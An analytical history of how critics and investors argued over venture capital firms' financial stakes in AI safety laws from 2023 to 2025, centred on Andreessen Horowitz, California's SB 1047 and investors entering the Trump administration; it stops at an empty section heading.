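# How the dispute over venture capital's financial motives in AI regulation shifted, 2023–2025

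## What investors stood to gain, and the first accusations (2023 to early 2024)

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies and keeps a share of the profit. Since 2023, several prominent American firms have campaigned against laws intended to make artificial intelligence safer, while owning shares in companies those laws would affect. Critics call this a conflict of interest, meaning that private gain could bias a judgement others rely on. The investors answer that they speak for startups, and that those who really profit from AI regulation are large AI companies and professionals who warn about AI for a living.

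The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was at the centre of the dispute. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser, founded it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. By 2023 it was one of Silicon Valley's most influential investors, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta.

People on both sides tend to treat three questions as one: how much the investors stood to gain, whether what they said was accurate, and whether they would have said it without the money. The answers can differ, since an investor or a professor can be right or wrong about a law regardless of how much money they have at stake.

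### How a venture firm earns money

Pension funds, universities and rich families supply most of the money in a venture fund. The firm's partners use it to buy shares in startups, called portfolio companies, and sell the shares years later, when a bigger company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. The partners collect a yearly fee, but the large rewards come from carried interest, their share of the fund's profit, which is commonly about 20%.

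Suppose a fund invests $1 billion, sells its holdings for $3 billion, and gives its partners 20% of the $2 billion profit, or $400 million. If a new law made the same holdings worth 10% less, the fund would sell them for $2.7 billion, and the partners would get 20% of a $1.7 billion profit, or $340 million. Their payout would fall by 15% because the original $1 billion goes back to the outside investors before any profit is shared.

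A law can also raise the value of a holding if it burdens the portfolio company's rivals more than the company itself. In the example, a 10% rise would take the partners' share to $460 million. If a giant laboratory can afford a licensing scheme and a ten-person startup cannot, the scheme hurts an investor in the startup and possibly helps an investor in the laboratory. A firm that owns both has conflicting interests. Owning AI shares is therefore not enough to show that a firm opposes AI laws, because its interest depends on which shares it holds and what the law requires.

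What should a listener do with the knowledge that a speaker has money at stake? A workable rule is that a financial stake lowers the weight of someone's word, but does not refute an argument. The first half follows from how testimony works as evidence. Hearing a claim should move a listener according to the ratio

P(speaker makes the claim | it is true) / P(speaker makes the claim | it is false).

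If an investor would say that a law will ruin startups whether or not it will, the statement is almost no evidence that it will. If making the statement costs the speaker money, it is strong evidence. But a listener can check an argument, such as "compliance has fixed costs, and fixed costs weigh more on small companies", without knowing who made it. This applies equally to investors, AI executives and salaried safety researchers.

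### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, using the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, which gave the laws a respectable public justification. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors were closed that day.

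Andreessen brought the idea into the AI debate in June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, welcomed regulation in testimony before Congress. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay on a16z's website, he credited the idea to "economists" in general and changed the example to national Prohibition in the 1920s. He described the Baptists of AI as people who sincerely believe that it threatens human existence, and the bootleggers as chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation creates a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source competition.

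He also wrote that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay people to attack AI, and that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He argued that the bootleggers get the law they want because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent, since Congress passed it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail" and the same banks then grew larger. By this argument, it makes little difference whether the Baptists are right, because the bootleggers will use them as cover either way. He feared the result would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

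Andreessen then conceded that it is not enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that the arguments of both groups should be considered on their merits. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no evolutionary history of fighting for survival, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error. He also objected that the believers propose no testable hypothesis. Within a page, though, he returned to motives, saying the believers' position was extreme enough to justify questioning them, which he would not normally do. He claimed that some believers exaggerate the danger to make themselves seem more important, that others are "paid to be doomers" and their statements should be processed "appropriately", and that the rest belong to a cult.

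Andreessen's cartel charge is sound in one respect, since heavy compliance costs can protect incumbents whether or not one trusts him. But he also accused particular executives of asking for regulation for this reason, and he gave no evidence beyond the banking parallel. A month later he repeated on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (2023) that a spokesperson for a16z declined to say which companies Andreessen meant.

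The argument is weaker when extended to salaried researchers, and it stretches Yandle's idea. A bootlegger profits from the rule itself, but a researcher with a grant to study AI risk gets paid whether or not a legislature acts, and may keep the grant longer if it doesn't. The researcher benefits from continued concern rather than from regulation, though that is still a fair reason to discount their unsupported word. The essay's evidence consists of hyperlinks, including one to a Stanford University report. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the whole essay, objected that this link leads to researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

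The scheme also lacks a term for people who profit from the absence of a restriction, though it has one for people who profit from a restriction.

### Did Andreessen disclose his own stake?

Andreessen's essay discloses his financial interest only indirectly. It ends by calling AI engineers heroes whom "my firm and I are thrilled to back", but does not say that a16z's funds own shares in AI companies, or that he would personally share in the profit if those companies grew faster under lighter rules. He claims a "front row seat" to the fights over moderating social media without mentioning that he was on Meta's board. Standard legal text under the essay refers to "portfolio companies of funds managed by a16z", but only as a source of information. Andreessen did not conceal his interest, since the essay appeared on a venture capital firm's website and anyone who knew what such a firm does could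 infer it. But he told readers to discount the word of people with salaries without suggesting that they also discount his own.

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, raised the point with Andreessen a few weeks later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Thompson said he mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk their book", that is, to promote what they already own. Andreessen joked that this was bigotry and that no other guest ever did such a thing. He added that a16z is an adviser under financial regulation, so he tries not to bring up specific companies. That is a decent reason for not listing the firm's holdings, but it doesn't explain why he left out the general fact that the firm had a financial interest. When Thompson later asked whether the investor or the public intellectual had written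 the essay, Andreessen spoke of the industry's duty to explain itself and of a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington, but did not address the investments.

Other critics applied Andreessen's scheme to him more bluntly. The technology critic Paris Marx wrote sarcastically in the newsletter Disconnect that Andreessen alone, in a world of opportunists, had no ulterior motive. Marx argued that optimism about AI raises the value of AI companies in the short term, whether or not they ever deliver, and that a16z had just been through the same cycle promoting cryptocurrency. That motive has little to do with regulation. Jacobs made the simpler point that the more AI succeeds, the more money Andreessen makes. Both are right that the incentive existed, but neither point bears on his claim about compliance costs or his claim that machines don't inherit a drive to conquer.

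A reply from within the industry is a better test of whether money explains Andreessen's view. Point Nine, another venture firm, was also investing in AI startups and stood to gain from enthusiasm about them. Its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agreed "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits but disputed what followed. One dissenter doesn't prove much, but the reply suggests that holding shares in AI startups isn't enough to produce Andreessen's opinions about risk.

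### The manifesto and the pledge

Andreessen's second essay of the year, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), appeared on 16 October. It is a long series of declarations about technology in general, most of them beginning "We believe", but its strongest language is about AI. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had its development not been blocked, are "a form of murder". His treatment of opponents changed a little from June, when he had called them cynics, cultists and dupes. He now described the enemies as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", including existential risk, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. He also listed regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies.

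Andreessen again left out his own holdings, but one passage works as an indirect answer to the charge of self-interest. He cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it produces, with the other 98% going to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". Even if that figure holds for AI, it is relevant to whether society gets a good bargain on average, not to whether investors are biased. The size of the sum a person might win or lose biases their judgement, and the partners in the example above still have $60 million at stake in the law however much their customers benefit. The figure also doesn't settle who bears the cost if a product does harm.

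*Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) pointed out that Andreessen attacked tech ethics and trust and safety while running a firm with a written code of ethics and sitting on the board of a company with a large trust-and-safety workforce. Axios took him to mean that these ideas had gone too far, not that they should be abolished, which is the most likely reading. His position then depends on where "too far" begins, which he does not specify in the manifesto.

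On 14 December, Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (2023) that a16z would get involved in politics for the first time, by funding candidates who shared its view of technology. He called the firm "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back candidates supporting "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He argued that startups needed a voice of their own because big technology companies already had representation in Washington and cared mostly about regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies. a16z later named this programme the Little Tech Agenda. On AI, he asked for rules about behaviour and opposed "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued six weeks earlier, had used the number of FLOPs in a model's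 training to decide whether its developer must report it to the government.

The pledge made a16z's financial interest easier to see than the two essays had, because the firm was promising money to politicians according to how they would treat the industries it invested in. The legal text at the foot of the page is also more open about that interest than either essay. It links to a list of a16z's investments and says of the firm's cryptocurrency holdings that a16z "is acting in its own financial interest". The pledge eventually grew into a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

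Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, had already mocked the manifesto in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*. He responded to the pledge within a week, in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023). He saw the pledge as the most common corporate behaviour presented as techno-optimism, in which a large company funds candidates who help its investments and opposes those who might hurt them. "I suppose it's only regulatory capture when someone else is benefiting from it", he wrote.

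Karpf also named specific a16z holdings, which the June critics had mostly not done. One was Civitai, a marketplace for AI models, where the news site 404 Media had found users offering bounties for deepfake pornography of people who had not consented. Another was Axie Infinity, a blockchain game that Karpf describes as a Ponzi scheme whose collapse hurt thousands of players in the Philippines. Naming companies makes the charge easier to test, because one can ask how a given law would affect a given business. But Karpf goes beyond his evidence when he reads Horowitz as implying that a16z's portfolio is off-limits while its competitors may deserve regulation. Horowitz did complain about Big Tech, but he did not ask for tougher rules on it, and he said that AI should operate within the law. The better-supported criticism is that Horowitz defined the public interest in technology in a way that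 matched his firm's interest, and offered no way to tell when the two might differ.

### The letter to President Biden

In November 2023, a16z made a factual claim that an expert could mark true or false, unlike the statements described so far. Biden had signed his executive order on 30 October, and it worried supporters of open-source AI, among others. Developers of open-source models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download. People did not need to own shares to worry about the order. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani asked whether developers could still publish weights and comply with it. They judged the order good news on paper, but thought its effect would depend on the details.

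Within days a16z had organised an open letter to the president. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer with 25 years in open-source projects, welcomed the letter as a defence of innovation and collaboration. But the letter also addressed a common safety concern, that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

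Researchers had not learned to see inside AI models, but Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, repeated the claim that they had to a US Senate forum on 6 December, in nearly the same words. The firm made the claim again in a submission to the British Parliament. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) compares open-source software to peer review and argues that heavy regulation is unnecessary because thousands of people read each line of code, find the flaws and fix them. That argument is reasonable for ordinary software, but a published AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and reading them does not tell anyone what the model will do. The comparison therefore holds for AI only if researchers can see inside the models. Casado named no study showing that they can, though his statement opens by complaining that people who warn of catastrophe offer "minimal or no data".

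Researchers objected quickly. Campaigners against advanced AI have collected the reactions in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It. The campaigners have a cause to advance, but the quotations are the relevant evidence here. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that it wasn't true. These admissions deserve more weight than the original claim because they embarrassed the people who made them. Later reporting also suggests the claim was false. In May 2024, Perrigo (2024) wrote in Time that people often describe AI as a black box,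 and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier laboratory now has a team trying to figure out what its own AI is doing.

Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, calls the claim a lie and attributes it to a choice of personal profit over truth. He reports that Casado kept it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months after retracting it, and that neither Casado nor a16z answered a request for comment. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that, as far as its authors know, nobody has corrected the record with either government. This is poor conduct, but it doesn't show that Casado knew the claim was false when he made it. Carelessness can also lead people to endorse a false claim, and Carmack's explanation was that he signed without reading closely. A conflict of interest can have an effect even if nobody lies, because it makes people more likely to miss errors that suit them. This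 convenient error got past a famous programmer, a head of AI research and the partners of a technology investment firm.

The retraction undermines Casado's comparison with peer review, which depended on people being able to see how a model works internally. It does not affect his arguments that academics who cannot afford to train large models depend on open ones, and that licensing would favour incumbents.

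### Andreessen against Khosla

By early 2024 a16z was treating open source as the clearest case of regulatory capture. Horowitz told Axios, in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The same accusation was soon made against another venture capitalist by name.

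Vinod Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. At the start of March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, Khosla defended the company on X, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. He argued that AI mattered more for national security than that project had, and that the United States had to win an economic and technological war with China. Andreessen took the comparison literally and argued that if AI resembled the atomic bomb, OpenAI and similar laboratories should have the security of a weapons programme, including staff vetting and defences against spies. He saw no such security at these laboratories, so he assumed that China was already stealing their work.

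Khosla's view closely matched his financial interest in OpenAI. The company sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, and a free model of similar quality limits what it can charge. Restricting open models would have protected one of the best investments of his career.

Andreessen's interests were more mixed, because a16z had also invested in OpenAI, as Techdirt notes. That holding alone gave him a reason to side with Khosla, yet his talk of a cartel since June had been aimed at companies like OpenAI, which is some evidence that he believed what he was saying. But his other interests gave him reasons to oppose Khosla. In December 2023 a16z had led a funding round of about $400 million for Mistral, a French company known for publishing its models' weights. He also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. And a venture firm's typical AI startup builds its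 product on another company's model, so it saves money when good models are free.

Two investors in OpenAI thus took opposite sides, so an OpenAI stake alone doesn't predict an investor's position, though each man's full set of interests predicts his fairly well. a16z was still defending open models in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) listed it with Microsoft, Meta and IBM among about 25 signatories of a letter on the subject. But it also still had the same reasons to want cheap models to build on, so its consistency doesn't show whether it acted from conviction or financial interest. Whether publishing weights helps China more than it helps American startups depends on what Chinese laboratories could build or steal if the weights weren't published, which can't be determined from either man's investments.

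## The fight over California's SB 1047 (2024)

In 2023 both sides argued about AI regulation in general, so there was seldom a legal text to check their claims against. That changed in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophes. a16z became its loudest opponent.

### What the bill required

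By that summer the bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and the computing cost more than $100 million. No existing model met both conditions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning one (training it further on new data), with a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

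Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation.

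Legislators softened the bill in August, before the final votes. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the limit on enforcement, and says this limit made the bill significantly less protective.

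### Would developers go to jail?

On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of spreading falsehoods about the bill. Y Combinator is an accelerator, which coaches very young startups and takes shares in them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer.

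Y Combinator had falsely claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The July text required officers to sign the certification under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a knowing lie, and Wiener pointed out that a wrong prediction made in good faith doesn't qualify. a16z had been more careful, saying that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability" on developers. That was literally true, but it omitted that criminal liability applied only to people who lied.

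In its reply, a16z accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that officers would have to judge vague risks and might be prosecuted for omitting a dire consequence, however unlikely. California's standard, as Brookings quotes it, requires a person to state that something is true while knowing it is false, so an officer who omits a disaster that seems far-fetched does not commit perjury. a16z argued more convincingly that lawyers would probably advise companies to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates less informative. The August amendments replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, so the bill that reached the governor carried no jail terms.

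### Did the bill cover startups?

Wiener wrote that startups had nothing to fear, because the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z replied that even early-stage startups "routinely exceed" that figure. It cited the many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million from investors.

But raising $100 million is very different from spending it on one training run. Suppose a startup raises that much and spends $60 million on computing, split evenly among six runs, and the rest on salaries, data and other expenses. Each run costs $10 million, a tenth of the threshold. The bill would apply only if the startup spent more on a single model than the entire $100 million it had raised.

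Venture industry figures suggest that few companies could afford to train a covered model. In a letter of 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, counted over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, or about $38 million each for all purposes (NVCA, 2024). But a few companies had raised far more than the average, and Wiener was too categorical. Mistral had raised about $400 million in a single round and could have trained a covered model with a little over a quarter of it. A company like that can also afford lawyers. a16z claimed that even well-funded startups have little money left for them, but its supporting footnote cites an article about OpenAI's losses.

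a16z was on firmer ground with fine-tuning, because that clause had no minimum cost. The law firm Orrick (2024), summarising the bill on 19 July, gave the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and no dollar figure. A company could therefore become responsible for a covered model after spending far less than $100 million of its own. Wiener's letter mentions the clause once and elsewhere says "only" $100 million models are covered.

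In 2024 the clause would still have applied to almost nobody. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, reaching the clause's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that a model's behaviour starts to change after further training on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to a leak, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

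However, computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the $30 million job would cost $7.5 million after four years, and the clause would begin to reach much smaller companies unless the state raised the threshold. The $100 million minimum protected firms that trained models from scratch, but the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. a16z had identified this defect, and the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), fixed it by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

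a16z's other claims about the clause were wrong. It counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, but their developers had trained them from scratch. The clause applied only to further training of a covered model, and no covered models existed. a16z also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill called lightly modified copies "covered model derivatives" and set no minimum size for them, but its duties fell on the "developer", defined as whoever did the original training or fine-tuned above the threshold. If Meta released a covered model and a startup adapted it slightly, Meta would remain responsible. Brookings also concludes that a16z misread this definition.

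### Would the bill shut down open-source models?

Nobody can switch off a model that other people have already downloaded, so requiring developers to do so would in effect ban them from publishing models. Wiener said the shutdown rule had always applied only to models a developer still controlled.

a16z quoted the definition back at him, and it had a case. Under the text then in force, a full shutdown meant stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The words about control appeared only in the second phrase. Yet the bill also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, which suggests that downloaded copies were exempt. Brookings calls the wording ambiguous, and that seems right. The committee's intention was clear enough, since its analysis had told open-source developers in June that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch.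 In August the Legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well.

The bill's ban on releasing anything with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was a more serious threat to open models. According to Brookings, determined users could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous one had been careless. Meta might then have hesitated to publish its largest models, which would have hurt startups that build on free models. This is a better argument for a16z's position than the claim that the bill regulated startups directly.

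a16z also made a plainly false claim during the campaign. As Lovely documents, it said that developers would have to "prove" their models could not possibly be used for the hazards the bill listed. The text asked for reasonable assurance, and stated that this did not mean certainty.

### The same portfolio as expertise and as motive

a16z introduced itself in its letter as a firm with over $35 billion in committed capital, whose funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. "As a result", it wrote, it had "keen insight" into the technology. Critics drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of fact. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, had argued three weeks earlier that a16z wanted a hands-off approach to AI because it was "invested in a bunch of AI startups".

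Investing in AI companies gives a firm both knowledge of them and a financial interest in them, so its argument should be judged by whether it draws on that knowledge. a16z was well placed to know how much AI startups spend on training. It could have said how many of its nearly 100 companies had ever spent $100 million on one model, without naming any of them, and that number would have done much to settle the dispute over startups. Instead, it cited a newspaper article about fundraising. The letter therefore gave Wiener little reason to defer to a16z's experience where it was most relevant.

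### The Little Tech defence

Four days after Wiener's letter, a16z's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a general answer to the charge of self-interest (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They call technology startups "Little Tech" and repeat Horowitz's 2023 complaint about regulatory capture and his promise to back politicians of either party who helped startups. On this account, the firm's interest coincides with the public's because startups bring competition and growth. They complain about AI regulators in one line and do not mention SB 1047.

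Karpf called the agenda "just a VC wish list", and two of its complaints support him. Andreessen and Horowitz objected to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups, and to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. When Google buys a startup, Little Tech loses a company to Big Tech, but the startup's investors and founders get paid. The prospect of a sale also helps new companies raise money, so investors aren't the only ones with reason to object to blocked acquisitions. Still, that objection is hard to reconcile with a programme for protecting small companies from large ones.

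Karpf also claimed that the agenda opposed having a regulator that prevents "outright fraud", but that position is not in the essay. His figures on political spending are more useful. By July a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, so SB 1047 was a small part of what the firm was fighting about.

In its August letter, the venture association argued that compliance burdens small teams most and that California would lose tax revenue if startups left. It also warned of imprisonment. But the association was criticising an out-of-date version of the bill. It objected to a test for "hazardous capability", a term the June amendments had deleted, and placed the planned regulator in a department that the same amendments had moved it out of. Carelessness explains the error just as well as dishonesty does, as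 was true of a16z's "black box" claim the year before, and both errors favoured those who made them.

The NVCA (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto in a second letter, sent on 12 September. It openly described how venture firms invest in startups and sit on their boards, so Newsom could see its interest in the bill. The association no longer mentioned prison, and it warned of uncertainty, high compliance costs and liability without discussing any of the bill's clauses. An association of investors could send nearly the same letter about any AI law, so the letter is weak evidence about SB 1047.

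### Hendrycks and Li

In July the charge of profiting from the bill was made against one of its supporters. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped to draft it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, which launched publicly on 16 July. Soon afterwards, Brandon Gorrell (2024) noted on the news site Pirate Wires that SB 1047 would require audits of large models and argued that Hendrycks could make money from a market he had helped create.

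This case fits Andreessen's idea of a bootlegger better than the salaried researchers he attacked, because Gray Swan might have profited from the rule itself. Hendrycks replied that the company did not plan to offer the audits the bill required, which would check whether a developer had followed its own protocol. Pirate Wires reasonably answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's testing tools to have something to show the auditors.

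Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it held no position on the bill, would not become an auditing company, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and continue as an unpaid adviser. He decided this only after the story broke, so it doesn't show that he had managed the conflict well. But the announcement came a month before the Legislature voted, when the bill's passage might have made the stake more valuable, and someone backing the bill for the money would have had good reason to keep it. A venture firm can't easily divest, since owning shares in startups is its business, but it can disclose its interest.

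Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", argued in Fortune on 6 August that the bill would damage universities, open-source developers and "little tech" (Li, 2024, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*). Neither the article nor her byline mentioned that she had founded an AI company or that a16z had invested in it. Lovely put the company's value at $1 billion and criticised the omission. His article includes no reply from Li and does not say whether he asked for one.

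Readers should have been told. But the omission does not make her arguments wrong, and some of them clearly come from her academic work. She wrote that university researchers depend on open models because they cannot match the computing power of large companies. Her account of the bill was less reliable. She predicted that a kill switch would "devastate" open source, relying on the harsher reading of an ambiguous clause, and she conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. She also complained that universities are short of computing power, without mentioning that the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for them.

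### Testing the two theories of motive

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did trade associations that represent large technology companies, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. a16z said in its own letter that nearly every major developer had raised concerns about the bill, but also argued that the certification rule would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". The big companies' opposition doesn't refute that economic argument, because a rule can help them against small rivals even if they would rather have no rule at all. It does count heavily against the suggestion that they were behind the bill.

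The critics' theory does somewhat better but doesn't explain the opposition as a whole. Investors with AI holdings mostly opposed the bill, as the theory predicts, but so did researchers at Caltech, several Democratic members of Congress, and trade groups far removed from venture capital, such as the California Land Title Association. Lovely, one of a16z's harshest critics, names Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics of the bill who argued in good faith. Two venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, were among the bill's registered supporters. They may have owned shares in companies that stood to gain from it, but their support again shows that being a venture investor does not determine someone's view of an AI law.

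Lovely thinks a16z could have influenced opponents who had no stake of their own, and describes its claims as passing through more reputable people until politicians repeated them as fact. Nancy Pelosi did cite Li's article when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. But the California Chamber of Commerce was already making the shutdown argument in June, so Li or Pelosi could have picked it up without help from a16z.

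More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill, some of them contradicting employers that were fighting it. Their support is good evidence of sincere concern because it put them at some personal risk, but it does not show that SB 1047 was well drafted.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted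 it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

Newsom worried that the bill left out dangerous smaller models, whereas a16z's main complaint was that it covered too many companies. His preference for judging AI by how people use it was closer to the position of a16z, which had argued that regulation should begin when a product reaches consumers. But the Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument, so the overlap does not show whose advice he took.

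a16z did have a route to the governor. Lovely reports that it hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist against the bill. What the adviser told him, and whether Newsom would have signed without that lobbying, is not publicly known. He was also hearing from OpenAI, Pelosi and other members of Congress from his own party, any of whom might have mattered more. After the veto he convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts in its analysis of the bill Wiener introduced next.

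## Investors in the Trump administration and the push to block state AI laws (2025)

Ten weeks after the veto, Martin Casado of a16z told a conference that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on AI regulation. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He admitted he had been "driving the conversation" over SB 1047, but thought investors should be one voice among several and hoped academics and technologists would now inform policymakers.

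This was a franker statement of interest than Andreessen had made in either of his 2023 essays. Within a week, Casado published *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), which pointed to hundreds of AI bills still circulating in the states. President-elect Trump was also giving other investors jobs in his administration, which would soon give them more influence over AI policy than a lobbyist has.

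### The endorsement of Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024, eleven days after publishing the Little Tech Agenda. They explained why in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) lists their three main complaints about the Biden administration as taxes, AI and blockchain technology. Andreessen said the proposal to tax unrealized capital gains at 25% a year was "the final straw". Under such a tax, a founder whose shares rose by $40 million could owe $10 million without selling any of them.

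Fortune's headline quoted the founders as saying that the future of their business was "literally at stake". Horowitz had also named the future of technology and of America in the same sentence. The founders stated a financial motive openly, but Andreessen put a tax first among his motives, so the endorsement is weak evidence about why he opposed AI safety laws.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. a16z had wanted this, but the Republican platform had promised it before the firm's founders endorsed Trump, so they may have backed him because he agreed with them.

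### Two investors take office

On 5 December 2024 Trump named David Sacks, co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, his "AI and crypto czar". Fortune (2024) reported that Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that June. An executive order of 23 January 2025 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) made him one of three officials in charge of writing an AI Action Plan within 180 days.

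On 22 December Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at a16z, as senior policy adviser on AI. On his podcast, *Aarthi and Sriram*, Krishnan had called Casado "my partner and friend" and described SB 1047 as "quite harmful". Partners who leave a venture firm often keep their carried interest in its existing funds, so resigning doesn't necessarily end their financial interest.

*How Silicon Valley's influence in Washington benefits the tech elite* (Bellan, 2025) reports that by May 2025, more than three dozen employees, allies and investors of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey had taken federal roles. Companies linked to the four men had collected contracts worth about $6 billion. These totals combine four very different businesses, and they don't show how much a16z gained or whether the appointees had any part in the contracts.

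Critics objected to Sacks's appointment within days. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) warned that the appointment gave private business another opportunity to benefit from government authority. The accusation had become more serious, because an investor who lobbies for his own holdings can at worst be called self-serving or misleading, while an official who does government work that affects his own holdings may be committing a crime.

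### What the law forbids

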